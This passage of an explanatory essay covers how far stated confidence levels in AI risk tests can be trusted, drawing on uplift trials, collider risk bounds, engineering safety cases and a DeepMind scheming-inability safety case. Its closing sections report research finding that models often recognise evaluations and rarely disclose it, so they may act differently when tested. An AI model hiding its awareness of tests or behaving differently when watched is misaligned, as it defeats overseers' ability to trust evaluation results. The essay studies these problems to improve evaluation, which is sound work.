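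The choice of participants may matter more than their number. In OpenAI's trial, experts gained more than students, though the experts also had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. Partway through RAND's trial, the researchers added a team with long experience of language models, and Walsh reports that it scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams. The researchers took this as a sign that who is on a team matters more than whether it has a chatbot. An average over ordinary volunteers could therefore miss a large uplift for the few people most able to exploit a model. In the laboratory trial, about 40 percent of the AI users never showed the models a picture of their work, and a determined attacker with months to practise might well learn to do so. But participants in that trial had a fully equipped laboratory, which most attackers would have to acquire.

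AI also changes faster than researchers can finish a trial. Companies released four new leading models while the novice trial was running, and the results took another six months to appear. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported that the mid-2025 models often gave participants wrong advice, sometimes recommending the wrong materials or methods, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. An upper bound measured with the older models therefore doesn't apply to the newer ones, however many people took part.

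The METR author suggests running a large trial about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model. If a trial reveals dangerous uplift, the developer can strengthen the safeguards on a model it still controls. The author accepts that this works only if a few months of extra risk are tolerable and the release can be reversed. A company that lets anyone download its model cannot recall the copies, so it would need the upper bound on uplift before release.

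## How far can a stated confidence level be trusted when the analysis may be wrong?

Every confidence level covers only sampling error, and assumes that the test measured what its designers thought it did. An upper bound on uplift, for example, allows for chance in who took part in the trial, but not for an unnoticed difference between the stand-in task and the real one, or for an arithmetic error.

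Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out how much this omission matters when a risk is very small. Suppose a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. This is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. To get the total, a reader has to allow for the possibility that it isn't:

total risk = (risk if sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance it is flawed).

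Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The total is then

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the scientists refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would fall by only 0.1 percent.

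The same doubts about the analysis would hardly change a calculated risk of 10 percent. The correction is large only for probabilities near 0 or 100 percent, and it moves them towards the middle, so an estimate that a catastrophe is almost certain would also be too high.

Experts may make serious mistakes more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all were checked as closely as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though they know a mistake could kill. Neither figure measures the error rate in risk assessments, and many errors would not change a report's conclusion. But these rates make it hard to believe that only one careful argument in a billion is flawed.

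Ord and colleagues sort flaws in an analysis by whether they lie in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was flawed when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because physicists of his time did not know that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, so they expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric. Someone testing an AI model could make the same kinds of mistake by misjudging which abilities an attacker needs, treating reworded prompts as independent, or relying on a grading program with a bug.

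### The safety of particle colliders

Ord and colleagues used particle colliders as their test case. In 1999, before Brookhaven National Laboratory started a new collider, some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Two groups of physicists, one reporting to Brookhaven and one from the European laboratory CERN, gave theoretical reasons why this should be impossible. They also pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or noticeable numbers of stars. From this they calculated upper bounds on the risk over the collider's planned ten years.

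Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied these bounds by the world's population, then about 6 billion.

| Review | Upper bound on the risk | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven group, most favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| CERN group, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Brookhaven group, intermediate assumptions | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |
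| Brookhaven group, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

The CERN group had called its result "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent replied that no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, and that a risk with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad. British policy on radioactive waste allowed a risk of about one in a million a year of killing a handful of people. Applied consistently to a risk of killing everyone on Earth, that policy would allow a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, even if future generations were given no value. The leader of the CERN panel thought it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

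Kent was right that the bounds alone could not justify the experiment, although they were consistent with no risk at all. Kent left open whether the theoretical arguments were enough. The Brookhaven group had described an early bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the group withdrew such remarks and said it relied on the theoretical arguments.

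Some physicists proposed a more lenient standard, accepting any risk smaller than that of extinction by an asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent objected that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. The fact that everyone dies eventually would not justify running a factory that killed 10,000 people a year.

In a note added in 2015, Kent asked what confidence level the Brookhaven bounds were supposed to have, since the physicists had not specified one. The bounds correspond to a danger that would have been expected to destroy the Moon once in its lifetime. The Moon would have had a 37 percent chance of surviving a danger that large, so these are 63 percent confidence bounds. For 95 percent confidence they would have to be three times as high, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three, and for 99.9 percent about seven times as high. The choice of assumptions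 matters far more, since it changes the Brookhaven bound by a factor of 500,000.

The CERN group's calculation had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, far larger than the risk the calculation was meant to bound. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be left to notice if it had been destroyed. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion a year, so correcting the flaw did not reveal a danger.

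### Is the risk under a flawed analysis just a guess?

An obvious objection to Ord and colleagues' estimate of one in a million is that it depends on an invented number, the one in a thousand risk they assign if the argument is flawed. If that risk is 10 percent, the total is 1 in 10,000. If it is one in a billion, the flaw makes no difference. They admit that this is the hardest term to estimate. For CERN's Large Hadron Collider, they instead calculated how low it would have to be to keep expected deaths within a limit of 1,000. Assuming one chance in 10,000 that the safety argument was flawed, the answer was below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody should assume a figure that low without giving a reason.

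People may have a reason to prefer one estimate of the risk if a safety argument is flawed. Discovering the flaw would leave them roughly where they were before anyone made the argument, so the estimate should be close to the risk they would have assumed then. For strangelets, that risk could be very small, because several unproven hypotheses about exotic matter would all have to be true. For an AI model expected to be much more capable than its predecessor, it could be large. Both estimates are judgements, but people can compare their reasons for them.

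*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the options. The engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had no large statistical trials to draw on. Leaving the second term out of the formula amounts to guessing that it is zero. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist did much the same when he spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster, even though the chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is far larger than that.

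Some critics worry that this reasoning would forbid every action, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that if there is no plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to cause disaster, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10 percent chance that they are right raises the overall risk to about one in 10 million.

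Adding an independent argument can raise confidence more than making an existing one more precise. The case against a black-hole disaster has three parts. Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate almost at once. If they don't, a black hole would be dangerous only if it also shed its electric charge quickly, which known physics makes unlikely. If both arguments fail, black holes would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If a flaw in the first means a 10 percent chance of a flaw in the second, the chance that both are flawed rises to 1 in 10,000. Kent warned of such a link in the strangelet case, because the bounds from cosmic rays relied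 on some of the same theory as the arguments they were meant to support.

### Doubt in safety cases

Engineers often have to combine many kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) asked how sure an expert has to be of such an argument. They use "confidence" to mean an expert's degree of belief that a claim is true, a meaning Neyman rejected for his confidence intervals.

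Suppose an expert believes with probability 1 − x that a system fails on less than a share y of the occasions when it is needed. The expert says nothing about how bad things could be if this belief is wrong. In the worst case the system would then fail every time, so the chance of failure on the next occasion is at most

(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy.

The doubt, x, counts as much in the formula as the claimed failure rate, y. An expert who needs to promise fewer than one failure in 1,000 might try to leave a margin by arguing for one in 10,000. The doubt must then stay below about 0.0009, so the expert needs about 99.91 percent confidence in the stronger claim. If the promise is one in 100,000, the expert needs more than 99.999 percent confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever express that much confidence or that anyone would believe them. With 95 percent confidence,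 the formula never gives a failure probability below 5 percent, however small the claimed failure rate.

It is extreme to assume that failure is certain if the claim is wrong. If the expert can also show that the true failure rate is at most 100 times the claimed rate, then 95 percent confidence in a rate of one in 1,000 limits the probability of failure to about 0.6 percent. That is still six times the claimed rate, and the expert needs a separate argument for the factor of 100.

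The same effect appeared when Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 specialists to judge a safety function of the kind used in nuclear plants. Three had strong doubts. The others were about 90 percent confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands, but the small chance they gave to a much higher failure rate raised the average implied by their beliefs to about one in 100. Regulators have sometimes responded to such doubts by assuming that a system is less reliable. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, concerns about how the protection software had been developed led assessors to treat it as ten times less reliable.

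### A safety case for an AI model

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in an argument that an AI model cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that involves checking the logic of a safety case, then looking for "defeaters" (reasons it might fail), and only then assigning probabilities.

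They worked through one small part of the case, the claim that a developer would detect any new kind of AI-assisted attack and take the model offline within seven days. This requires three things to happen on time:

1. Monitoring detects the attack within one day. Barrett and colleagues gave this a probability of 0.6.
2. The developer updates the safety case within five days (0.9).
3. The developer takes the model offline within one day (0.8).

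The three figures multiply to 0.43. Including four further assumptions, about whether the evidence supports each step and whether the steps together support the claim, lowers the result to about 0.2. A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead, and because they exceed 100 percent here, it gives no confidence. Barrett and colleagues chose these inputs only for illustration. More importantly, they show that 95 percent confidence in this one claim requires about 99.3 percent confidence in each of the seven components. For 99.9 percent, each would need about 99.986 percent, and the full safety case has many more components.

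Multiplying also assumes that the components are independent, although several of them may depend on the same team and budget. Each added claim lowers the product, so a thorough case can look worse than a careless one. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by hand, so the result again depends on their judgement.

To make the judgements more consistent, Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of a language model play experts in different fields, with up to five rounds to revise their estimates. The resulting estimates were a 66 percent chance that evaluators under pressure would bias their choice of tasks and a 67 percent chance that developers would have incentives against shutting a model down. These varied by only a few percentage points across ten repeats, but the same model asked the same question should give similar answers whether or not they are accurate. The method was better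 calibrated than a human forecasting site on 100 questions with known outcomes, but there is no comparable record of how often evaluators choose biased tasks.

In a later review, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) chose not to use numbers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the relevant abilities on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. They thought any likelihood ratio would be highly subjective, partly because the pieces of evidence overlapped. The main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing, and a more exact calculation could not settle them.

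The review also questioned the theory behind the tests, which was DeepMind's argument that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to do severe harm. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone hiding anything. If severe harm doesn't require stealth, even a perfect test of stealth can't establish that a model is safe. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds a new example case around DeepMind's argument but says that the case is still too immature for a confidence figure.

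### What 99.9 percent can mean

Suppose a developer tests the hypothesis that a model is dangerous and clears it at 99.9 percent confidence. If the test is valid, a dangerous model has at most a 0.1 percent chance of passing. Now let q be the chance that the test is invalid in a way that lets every dangerous model through, and let α be the significance level. A dangerous model's chance of passing is then at most

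(1 − q) × α + q.

| Chance that the test is invalid | Stated confidence 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 24% | 21% | 20% |

If the test has a 1 percent chance of being invalid, "99.9 percent" describes the sampling error correctly but understates the chance of missing a danger by a factor of 11. Raising the confidence level gains little once the significance level (100 percent minus the confidence level) is about as small as the chance of an invalid test. Ruling out a 1 percent failure rate with 99.9 percent confidence instead of 95 percent takes 389 more requests without a failure. If the chance of an invalid test is 20 percent, the developer would do better to spend that effort on checking the test.

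The value of q is also a guess, but a value below 0.1 percent would need strong support. By the rule of three, evaluators would need about 3,000 similar tests, all checked by other means and found valid, to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one test in 1,000 is invalid. AI evaluators have nothing like that record, and they have evidence of one way their tests could be invalid.

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. For a random pair with one of each, the models rated the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* found that the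 ability also increases with model size.

Models do not always disclose that they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80 percent of evaluations but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Testers who look for signs of this awareness in a model's written reasoning may therefore miss most cases.

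These percentages are not estimates of q, because a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere, in which case the result stands. Li and colleagues also asked their models directly, which probably reveals more recognition than would arise unprompted, and they had to assume the models answered honestly. They conclude that results from an easily recognised test have "conditional" validity, because a safety case must allow for the model behaving differently in real use.

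Some evaluators have already withheld results or verdicts because they doubted their tests. Anthropic withheld full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that the situations looked like tests, according to a passage of the model's system card quoted by Willison (2025). The set consisted of many variants of only three scenarios, so running more variants would not have helped. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on another leading model for the same reason. OpenAI tells readers of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to interpret an absence of observed failures alongside its findings on whether the model recognises tests.

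A second test, like a second argument, helps only if it would fail for a different reason than the first, and a model that can detect one test can probably detect another of the same kind. Examining a model's internal activity is a more independent check, because it does not rely on what the model writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that all six models it studied, which were open to inspection, distinguish tests from real use internally. As Li and colleagues note, outside researchers cannot examine the most advanced closed models this way, so the check depends on the developer carrying it out or giving someone else access.
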